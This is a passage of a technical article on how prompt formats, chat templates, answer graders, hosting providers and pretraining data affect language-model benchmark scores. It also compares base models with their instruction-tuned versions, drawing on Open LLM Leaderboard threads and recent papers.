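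The chat template also separates "Answer:" from the model's answer, which directly follows it in the plain prompt. With the template, "Answer:" ends the user's message and the reply begins after another marker, where a tuned model may be more likely to write "The" or "Sure" than a letter. The harness can add an opening such as "The answer is:" after that marker, which is the prefilling that helped Llama 3.1 8B.

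A prompt can still be unsuitable with the chat template turned on. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options, for keeping the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the older plain-text prompt. Qwen 3 models should reason between their own special markers, but this prompt doesn't let them.

Chat templates can lower scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests models on 200 maths questions with and without a chat template, giving one solved example each time. Accuracy fell in all six models when the template was used, usually substantially. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French-English model family, reports only occasional drops, in certain tuned models on specific tasks. Neither paper establishes the cause.

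Hugging Face added templates to the Open LLM Leaderboard with its second version, which it announced in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Whoever submitted a model chose the setting, and Hugging Face's *FAQ* adds that it came on automatically for chat models. The leaderboard then rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing earned 0:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

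A wrong chat-template setting could greatly lower a model's score. In *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, the developer pankajmathur complained that another user had submitted the model orca_mini_v6_8b with the template on. The model scored 1.38 on MMLU-Pro on the leaderboard. In the developer's own run without the template, it scored 35.64% before rescaling, which is 28.5 on the leaderboard's scale.

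That run also laid out the solved examples differently, so the template may not explain the whole MMLU-Pro gap. But IFEval has no solved examples, and the leaderboard's score on it was 1.11, against 33% to 46% in the developer's run, depending on whether one counts prompts or individual constraints. Near-zero results on such different tests suggest that the template was faulty or wrong for this model, so they are weak evidence of how templates affect models in general.

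The automatic setting also meant that a base model and its tuned version usually got different prompts. At the launch, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a normalized score of 4.92 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its base model scored 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive tuning had damaged expert knowledge. But the leaderboard scored GPQA from the probabilities of the options, so the tuned model may instead have scored low because it was about to write something other than one of the options.

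### Solved examples as text or as earlier turns

With the template on, the harness can write all the solved examples into the user's message, above the real question, or turn each example into a past exchange, with the question in a user's turn and a single letter, such as "B", in an assistant's turn. In the second case, the model continues a conversation in which the assistant has replied only with letters. EleutherAI's harness uses past exchanges by default and has a setting to switch them off.

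The layout of a prompt can determine which of two models scores higher. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2-1.5B on the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, using 16 versions of each prompt that combined four wordings with four orders of the options. Without examples, Llama led by 3.8 points. With two solved examples written above every question, Qwen led by 16.6 points because Llama's accuracy dropped. That drop disappeared when Li and Ni gave the same two examples as earlier chat turns.

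Each figure is an average over the 16 versions, so an unlucky wording can't explain this reversal. But such reversals are uncommon. Li and Ni found 16 among 270 pairs of models on four tests, and most of these involved Llama-3.2-3B. Averaging the results with and without examples would have put Qwen 6.4 points ahead on ARC-Easy and hidden the reversal.

Mismatched layout settings don't always explain why results fail to replicate. Pretergeek, in *I can't replicate results*, reported that a fine-tuned model had scored about half as much on the leaderboard as in local runs. The maintainers pointed out that the local runs applied the chat template but not the multi-turn layout, and told the user to switch on both or neither. That mismatch could explain the gap on MMLU-Pro, which had five solved examples. It can't explain the similar gaps on IFEval and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, because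 the leaderboard settings published by Hugging Face gave those tests no examples.

Prompt formats still vary within single papers. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) tests its tuned models on the MATH competition problems with four examples given as earlier chat turns, and on the GSM8K school problems with eight examples in a plain prompt. It prompts every model the same way on each benchmark, so comparisons within the paper are fair, but comparing its scores with another paper's requires checking the prompt settings in both.

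### Why Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 2.72

The Hugging Face user invalid-access (2024), in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, asked why Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored only 2.72% on the leaderboard's hard maths test. The test consists of the 1,324 most difficult problems in MATH, and the model was marked correct on 36 of them. Rescaling doesn't change the score because the test has no answer options to guess from.

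No maintainer answered in that thread, but maintainers described two separate problems elsewhere. One was answer format. SandInTheDunes asked about a similar result for a Qwen model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. A maintainer replied that it had the same issue as the tuned Llama 3.1 models, which gave good answers in a different format from the solved examples and had them counted as incorrect by the software.

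In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the maintainers told ChuckMcSneed that an answer had to appear inside a fixed closing statement ending "I hope it is correct". Researchers had introduced this wording with Minerva, an earlier Google maths model. The prompt included it only in the examples, with no instruction to use it, so a tuned model that ended its answer in its usual way got no credit.

The other problem was a fault in the leaderboard's parser, the code that reads the answers. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, MaziyarPanahi noticed that the leaderboard now showed 31% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while the published file of its individual answers implied a much lower score. The maintainers said that Meta had helped them find the fault, and that they had rerun the extraction on the model's saved replies and updated the score but forgotten to update the file.

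Llama's score rose from 2.72% to about 31% without any new replies. If both figures refer to the same run, the parser caused most of the shortfall. It is less clear how much the format also lowered the score. The maintainers pointed to answer files that showed a zero for most replies, but those files may still have contained the old parser's marks.

### Changing the grader

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a more thorough fix, which replaced the parser with Math-Verify. This program looks for a mathematical answer anywhere in the reply and checks whether it equals the reference. The old grader found no answer in "So it's 1/9" and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

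Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 user-submitted models with a new grader. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores and DeepSeek models nearly tripled theirs, because they usually put the final answer in a box and the old grader couldn't extract boxed answers. When it launched the second leaderboard, Hugging Face had observed that some chat models did much worse at maths than their base models, and had suggested that tuning impaired their maths by making them too wordy. The old grader evidently caused some of that gap.

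A grader can also change the comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, applied two graders to 500 MATH problems. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts was right. These are some of the results, in percent, with the gap as tuned minus base:

| Model | Standard grader: tuned | Base | Gap | Math-Verify: tuned | Base | Gap |
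|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 85.8 | −12.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 | 88.8 | −10.8 | 84.4 | 85.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8 | 52.6 | +7.2 | 56.8 | 53.2 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 94.2 | 93.8 | +0.4 | 88.6 | 89.0 | −0.4 |

Under Math-Verify, Qwen3-14B solves four fewer problems out of 500 after tuning, a difference well within chance. Under the standard grader, it seems to have lost a good deal of mathematical ability. Kimi K2's two versions differ by only two problems under each grader, in opposite directions, so neither grader shows a real difference between them.

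Math-Verify also rejects some correct answers. Munjal and colleagues checked by hand and found that it rejected a correct answer of ¼ because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a bare "C" where the reference had the letter in brackets.

The team also extracted answers differently from the two versions of each model. The tuned models had to write JSON, and the team used a repair program on replies that weren't valid JSON. For the base models, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, picked out the first final answer. Maths notation is full of backslashes, which have a special meaning in JSON, so the required format may have corrupted some of the tuned models' answers.

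### Patterns, trained extractors and judge models

The cheapest way to read a written answer is a *regular expression*, a pattern that a program searches for in the text. This one looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to D:

```python
re.search(r"answer is \(?([A-D])", reply)
```

The extraction pattern correctly finds C in "The answer is C", but in "The answer is Beta cells" it matches the B in "Beta" and records option B, the kidneys. Requiring the letter to stand alone would fix this case. Evaluators usually improve their patterns this way, by fixing one failure at a time.

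A well-tested extraction program makes few mistakes on short answers. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a researcher read 1,280 replies, nearly all of which the software had marked wrong or unreadable, and disagreed with the extraction result in 17 (1.3%). These included 1 of 106 replies for MMLU and 10 of 253 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Because the check concentrated on apparent failures, it would have missed most cases in which the software credited the model with an answer it hadn't chosen.

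A trained extractor is a language model that has learned to find the answer in a reply. *xFinder* (2024) describes one that looks for the sentence with the final answer, even when the tested model has restated the question around it, and returns "No valid answer" if there is none. A similar classifier in *My Answer is C* matched 99% of hand labels on opinion questions. Both learn from labeled replies, so their accuracy may fall on a model that writes differently.

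Evaluators can also use a general-purpose model to judge the reply. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared a judge model and regular expressions against 1,200 human judgments and chose the judge model, even though its prompts had told the models to write "the answer is X".

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, go further and remove the options. The model answers the bare question in its own words, and a second model, the matcher, decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. An ordinary judge without a reference has to work out for itself whether the answer is right, which is harder. To measure how well a grader agrees with the true marks, Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π:

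$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies on which the two sets of marks agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect by chance. If two graders each accept 80% of replies, chance alone gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a π of only 0.69. On the hardest MATH problems, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Scott's π |
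|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the answer key graded answers far more accurately than a very large one without it. The reference grades came from Math-Verify, which is imperfect, but Chandak's team also graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA by hand. On those two benchmarks, recent models given the answer key agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

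The 0.26 differs in meaning from the other figures because none of the disagreements came from misreading an answer. In 85% of them, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without seeing it. One reason is that the options contain many clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among MMLU-Pro's ten options without showing it the question, and it was right 41% of the time.

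Answer matching therefore removes the letter problem by changing the test. It suits questions with one specific answer, such as the one about insulin, but evaluators have to rewrite or drop items like "Which of the following is true?"

### When a format failure should count as wrong

SandInTheDunes objected to the leaderboard's strict grading, arguing that in practice people care about whether the answer is good. The maintainers replied that users want a model to copy the layout of the examples they give it, for instance when it writes data. Both demands are reasonable, but a single score can't show which one a model has failed to meet.

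A strict grader gives credit only for answers that are right and in the required form. If *F* is the share of replies in that form and *A*<sub>F</sub> is the accuracy among them:

$$\text{strict score} = F \times A_F$$

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and uses the required form 70% of the time, while another is right 60% of the time and uses the form 98% of the time. If being right and using the form are independent, the strict scores are 56% and 59%, so the model that is worse at math scores higher.

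If people read a test as a measure of knowledge or mathematics, the evaluator should therefore count any clear answer and report *F* separately. The leaderboard had particularly little reason to penalize format in its maths test, because IFEval already measured format and had equal weight in the average. A model should lose the point for a format failure when the test measures format, or when its output goes straight to a program that can't read any other format. In either case the prompt should state the requirement explicitly, since a tuned model may use the examples to help solve the problem without copying the format of their last line.

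A refusal, or a reply that names two options, contains no usable answer and scores zero on a knowledge test, though it is useful to count such replies. A reply that the software cut off can't be used to judge the model and should be run again with a higher limit. The leaderboard's first version scored cut-off replies on GSM8K. It ended each reply at the first colon, so a model that began "Let's work this out step by step:" never reached its answer. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 there and later did well on harder maths.

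### GPQA and the case for smaller effects

Most of these failures involve older or smaller models. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmarks, found much less trouble with current reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The harnesses certainly differ. *Temperature* in this comparison is a setting for randomness, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token:

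| Harness | Form of answer requested | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | None | Yes | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Final answer as a letter | No | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Last line with "Answer:" and the letter | No | 0.5 |

Even so, developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond matched those from independent runs. Epoch AI also ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with various prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much.

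With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so the test was too small to detect a prompt-related drop of 2 or 3 points. It does rule out a drop close to Llama's 28 points. The answer is easy to extract when a model reasons at length and then states a letter, and GPQA has only four possible answers. Free-form mathematics answers are harder to parse, and the choice of grader still changed Kimi K2's scores on them by about 5 points in 2026.

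### The same weights on different hosts

Epoch AI found larger differences between companies that host the same open-weight model. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces measurements by Artificial Analysis of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The figures are medians of 32 runs, in percent:

| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
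|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and three others | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – |

A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's result to an old version of vLLM, a program for running language models, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level. Updating vLLM raised the score by four problems out of 30. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, so its customers weren't using the original weights.

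Amazon's lower score may have had a similar cause to Azure's. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many hosts, the effort setting didn't get through, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts returned empty replies or cut replies off before they reached the advertised limit. Newer models such as GLM-4.6 fared worse than established ones such as Qwen3.

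In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried a question up to three times after an error and marked it wrong if the errors continued, so the results reflect both the quality of the answers and the reliability of the service. It doesn't do this for the scores it publishes. If a leaderboard did, errors from a busy server would lower a model's score even on questions the model could answer.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes from a wider set of measurements that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer is using. Hosts also differ in their safety filters, the length of text they accept and their use of *quantization*, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. Running the weights locally avoids the host's choices.

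## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

If a tuned model scores higher than its base model, tuning may have added a new ability or made an existing one easier to elicit. In the second case, a good prompt or a few more attempts should bring the base model's score close to the tuned model's.

### Gains from readable answers

Part of a gain can come from the grader. Let *F* be the share of replies that contain a readable answer and *A* the accuracy among those replies, with *b* for the base model and *t* for the tuned one. The gain then splits into two parts:

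$$F_tA_t - F_bA_b = (F_t-F_b)\,A_b + F_t\,(A_t-A_b)$$

Suppose a base model gives a readable answer half the time and is right in 60% of those cases, so it scores 30%. After tuning, it gives a readable answer 98% of the time and is right in 65% of those cases, so it scores 63.7%. Of the 33.7-point gain, 28.8 points come from readability and 4.9 from greater accuracy. This split assumes that the base model would have been right equally often on the questions where its reply was unreadable, which nobody can check from the score alone.

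In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned Llama 2 13B on 20,000 FLAN-style examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 0.7% and the tuned model 51.0%. With solved examples, the base model scored 58.2%. Tuning therefore seems to raise the score by about 50 points or lower it by about 7, depending on whether the base model's prompt included solved examples.

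The table lists a chance score of 25% for this test, which suggests that the prompts offered four options. The base model scored 0.7%, far below chance, so the software almost certainly found no usable answer in most of the model's replies.

Tuned models can have the same problem. Mistral 7B scored 29.7% on GSM8K as a base model without examples and 1.9% after the same FLAN-style tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues noticed that this tuned model tended to add extra text and sometimes printed every option with a check-mark emoji beside the one it chose. A second version of Mistral, which they tuned to write its own examples before answering, scored 53.3%.

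### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style to use when answering people. If that is right, most gains from tuning come from making it easier to draw out knowledge and capabilities the base model already has.

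LIMA is a LLaMA model tuned on only 1,000 examples. Its replies generally beat those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much tuning data, and, by a smaller margin, those of DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF. Google's Bard gave a better reply than LIMA 42% of the time. GPT-4 did better than LIMA overall, but as the judge, it still chose LIMA's reply over its own 19% of the time.

Tuning on 1,000 examples can be enough to make a base model a good conversational assistant. Preference comparisons are weaker evidence about capabilities, because preferring one model's reply to an ordinary request doesn't show which model could solve harder problems.

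The hypothesis is also vague, since it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length in bits. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to a model's parameters θ and must reach a score δ on a task *T*:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

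On this definition, the hypothesis claims that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team built programs in three ways and recorded their lengths and scores:

- A prompt with solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.
- A set of training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before the test.
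- The parameters of an adapter, a small add-on to the network that the team had trained beforehand.

The program stores its prompt or training examples in compressed form, using the model's predictions. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length.

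Without help, the pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The program holds about as much information as a short paragraph of plain text, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic. A program of 3,992 bits also raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

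### The case against the hypothesis

Lambert and a team led by Raghavendra both reject the strong form of the hypothesis because scores keep rising long after the first few examples. They argue that a model that already had the ability should reach its best score quickly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a very high score may require more information than a good one. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

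This reply saves the hypothesis by weakening it. In the new definition, the team deliberately sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be or how low a "high" score may be, so it is hard to say what result would refute the weaker claim.

The team's own results for SmolLM3 are the best evidence against the original claim that post-training only gives access to what the pretrained model already has. Using prompts, fine-tuning and adapters, the team got a best score of 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained model. This took a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's own parameters. After the developers' full post-training, the model scored 82.8%. The equivalent scores on IFEval were 49.6% and 70.5%. If the claim were right, one of the team's methods should have come closer to the post-trained scores.

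The 24-point difference on GSM8K may not all be new ability. The methods set only a lower limit on what the pretrained model could do, since a better method might raise its score. The developers also included training data for both tests in SmolLM3's post-training, so the model may have improved at these particular tests more than at maths or following instructions in general.

Chen, Perin and colleagues raise another criticism. They retrained only a model's output layer, found that this wasn't enough for reasoning tasks, and concluded that reasoning takes more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne's team replies that retraining this layer is a poor method, because other programs of the same length scored much higher on GSM8K. This seems right, since an ability can be easy to reach in other ways even when retraining the output layer fails.

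The first large improvement over an unprompted base model usually takes very little information, which suggests that it comes mostly from drawing out abilities the model already has. Improving from a well-prompted base model to a fully tuned one can take much more information, and for small models on maths, this second improvement is too large to dismiss as a change in style.

### Do base and tuned models succeed on the same tasks?

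If tuning mainly provides access, tuned models should do well on the tasks that their base models can do with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each of 21 tasks, they compared the tuned model without examples to its base model with examples. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* tasks is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

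Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between task *i*'s ranks in the two models' lists of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two lists have the same order, and 0 means no relation. The published average scores for Llama 2 13B give a correlation of about 0.68.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, but a correlation across tasks can't establish a limit. Two unrelated models would probably show a positive correlation too, because some tasks are harder than others for almost any model and the 21 tasks use different scoring scales. For example, a good translation may score 33 while good yes-or-no answers score 80.

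Individual tasks are more informative. On SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the base model scored 37.0% when given examples, which is close to chance. The tuned model scored 80.7%, but it had trained on SNLI, so it may simply have learned the task.

A better test used a tuned version of the model that had not been trained on any tasks of this type. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it scored 66.3%, where chance is 50%. The base model, given examples, scored 51.5%. This suggests that tuned models can solve some tasks their base models can't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because examples may be a poor way to explain this task to a base model, and a clearer prompt might have raised its score.

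The results are more consistent on six tasks from BIG-Bench and GSM8K, which were unlike anything in the tuning data. On tracking shuffled objects, for instance, the base model scored 14.0% and the tuned one 13.2%, both close to the 14% expected by chance. Light instruction tuning evidently doesn't create that skill. But the tuning used only 20,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, so the finding may not extend to current post-training.

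### Twenty attempts at school maths

Munjal and colleagues reached a more surprising result with newer models. They compared eight base models with their tuned versions, 16 models in all, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, again giving credit for a problem if any of 20 attempts was right. These are the GSM8K results for six of the pairs, in percent:

| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
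|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | 61.9 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.67 points lower than its base model. Adding eight examples raised the tuned model's score by 33 points and the base model's by less than 5. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns, while base models can reason without help.

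The low scores in the first column are unlikely to reflect mathematical ability. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the tuned Kimi K2, a model more than a thousand times its size, by 17 points. The tuned Qwen3-8B solved only 67.9% of the problems in 20 attempts, yet it scored 95.7% in another team's evaluation (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026, *How2Everything*), apparently with its long reasoning switched on. The required JSON format may have caused the low scores, and the examples may have helped mainly by showing the tuned models how to produce it.

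The 20 attempts also differed between the two groups. For the base models, the software took the 20 most likely first tokens and continued from each one, always choosing the most probable next token. This guarantees 20 different openings. For the tuned models, it sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 0.05, which makes them nearly identical. Temperature *T* changes the probability of each token *k* like this:

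$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.05 raises the ratio of two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a model sampling at temperature 1 picks the second token four times in ten. At 0.05, the odds of picking it fall to (0.4/0.6)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300.

This matters a lot when one success is enough. If a model solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

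$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 20%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 98.8%. If all 20 attempts are copies of one, it stays at 20%. The base models' attempts weren't fully independent, but they were much closer to it than the tuned models' were. The experiment in effect gave the base models many chances and the tuned models little more than one. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left testing both groups with identical sampling to future work.

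Even with identical sampling, counting a question as correct if any of 20 attempts succeeds would hide much of the benefit of tuning. A base model that is right on 20% of attempts and a tuned model that is right on 90% would both score close to 100%, but a user who asks once would notice the difference. The measure would be useless on a four-option test, where random guessing would score about 99.7%.

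Guessing may also explain some results on MedCalc, a set of just over 1,000 clinical calculations. The smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 93.3% of the items in the diagnosis category, while the tuned Kimi K2 solved 68.3%. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, and if the answers to these items are too, 20 different openings could include the right number without any calculation.

The published MedCalc tables also seem to contain errors. Two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, have the same scores in six of seven categories. The row for Qwen3-0.6B with one example is identical to the row for Qwen3-8B without examples. The test needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the reported advantage of base models.

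On MATH-500, tuning seems to help small models under either grader. The tuned Llama 3 3B led its base by 30.6 points under Math-Verify and by 38.2 points under the standard grader. A lead that large is hard to dismiss because the base models had a sampling advantage, although part of it may still come from format.

### Reinforcement learning and the answer format

Large gains on maths tests after reinforcement learning may also reflect both better formatting and better maths. The program that checks answers during training rewards a reply only if the answer is correct and the program can find it. Training therefore improves format and accuracy together, even if the developer cares only about accuracy. A skeptic can argue that much of the gain comes from format, or that the researchers made the base model's starting score too low by giving it a poor prompt.

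The GSM8K results for Olmo 3 32B show how much the measured gain from training depends on the starting score. The base model scored at most 29.6% without help and 72.2% with a 545-byte program. If reinforcement learning took this model to 75%, a paper could report a gain of at least 45 points over the unprompted base model or about 3 points over the well-prompted one. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would be a useful measure of what training added.

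A control run that rewards the required format whether or not the answer is right would test the format explanation more directly. Any gain from that run couldn't come from learning which answers are correct. Comparing that gain with the gain from an ordinary run would show how much rewarding correct answers contributed.

Chang and colleagues' test, How2Bench, has 7,000 everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. For each goal, the model must write a set number of steps, and a language model judges whether any mistake or omission would prevent someone from reaching the goal. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 80.5% of a sample.

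Chang and colleagues applied the same supervised tuning and reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. Supervised tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points to each copy. The gain from reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 points for a copy with 10% of its pretraining to 20.3 points for the fully pretrained model. They argue that the weaker copies should also have been able to gain from learning the format, so most of the improvement must come from something else.

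The argument is convincing for this test, particularly because errors such as writing the wrong number of steps stopped falling early in pretraining while scores kept rising. By the time reinforcement learning began, the model had little left to learn about the format. A base model taking a maths test with a strict parser still has much to learn about the format, so this result doesn't rule out that maths gains come from learning it.

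It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the ability. A copy with 10% of its pretraining presumably wrote few valid procedures, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. The growing gains fit the view that reinforcement learning makes a model do reliably what pretraining already made possible.

Length was a bigger problem than format in this experiment. Without a reward for staying close to the reference length, the models wrote procedures up to 1.53 times as long and appeared to improve a lot, probably because the judge gave detailed procedures higher scores. With the length reward, Qwen3 8B still improved from 38.5% to 48.6%.

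The same training on how-to procedures raised Olmo 3 7B Think's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 44.5% to 49.6%. The gain was unexpected because the procedures contain little university-level science or law. The two Qwen3 models gained only 1.0 and 1.5 points. Olmo may have become better at ending its reasoning with a clear answer, as it probably did when its developers added format-constraint data, but Chang's team didn't examine the cause.

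### Separate rules for base and tuned models

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, doubt that base and tuned scores are comparable at all, because a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Pretraining rewards a likely continuation, and good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes. After a multiple-choice question and the word "Answer:", a base model might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong. This reply could score zero even if it is an excellent prediction of a textbook page.

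A base model can also give a correct answer without using logic. Researchers have found a mechanism in one language model that picks out whichever name in a passage hasn't been repeated. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", this rule would produce C, the valid conclusion.

The first point is a good reason not to treat a base model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability. It is a weaker reason when solved examples make a correct answer the natural continuation, as they did for Llama 2 13B on GSM8K. The second point also applies to tuned models, because tuning doesn't remove the shortcuts a network learned in pretraining. A base model's score is best read as a lower limit that depends on the prompt.

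That limit is probably furthest from the true value in small models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared demanding and undemanding ways of testing the same skill. To test grammar, for example, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave a higher probability. Models did worse on the demanding version, and the gap was smaller for models that were larger or had been trained for longer. A test that requires a specific form of answer may therefore exaggerate the benefit of tuning more in small models than in large ones.

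One solution is to test each kind of model in the way that suits it. *Global PIQA* (2025), which tests everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, scores base models by cloze, dividing each solution's log-probability by its length in bytes. Tuned models are given the candidate solutions, write a reply of up to 2,048 tokens, and get credit if a program finds the right choice in the reply. The team recommends written answers for most purposes and uses them for all its main results.

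Each rule gives its own kind of model a fair chance. But anyone who subtracts a base model's cloze score from its tuned version's written score gets the sum of two effects:

$$W_t - C_b = (C_t - C_b) + (W_t - C_t)$$

*W* is a written-answer score and *C* is a cloze score. The first bracket is the effect of tuning under the same scoring rule. The second is the effect of changing the rule for the tuned model. This effect includes the model's ability to compare the options and work through the problem before answering.

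The results that Lee's team published for Mistral Small 24B on HellaSwag, without examples, show how far apart these numbers can be. Letter scoring stands in here for written answers, because both show the model the options:

| Comparison | Base, % | Tuned, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze for both | 81.0 | 80.7 | −0.3 |
| Letters for both | 25.2 | 86.3 | +61.1 |
| Cloze for the base, letters for the tuned model | 81.0 | 86.3 | +5.3 |

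The mixed comparison gives the most believable scores for each model, but its 5.3-point gain comes entirely from the change of rule.

Small samples make the differences on Global PIQA even harder to interpret. Each language in its main set has only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. A 5-point difference between a base model and its tuned version in one language could easily be due to chance.

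If the weights are open, an evaluator can also run the cloze test on the tuned model, which gives *C*<sub>t</sub> and separates the two effects. Testing the base model on written answers again, this time with a few solved examples in the prompt, would show how much of the remaining gap a better prompt can close.

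## Comparing model families trained on different amounts of test-like data

Models from different families have different pretraining, unlike a base model and its own tuned version. Since about late 2023, many developers have included question-answering examples in pretraining. Two models labeled "base" can therefore differ greatly in how much their training prepared them for a multiple-choice test, even when they are evaluated with the same harness and scoring rule.

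### Instruction data in pretraining

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its actual questions. Developers' own reports describe several ways of doing this:

- The teams behind Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data into the pretraining text.
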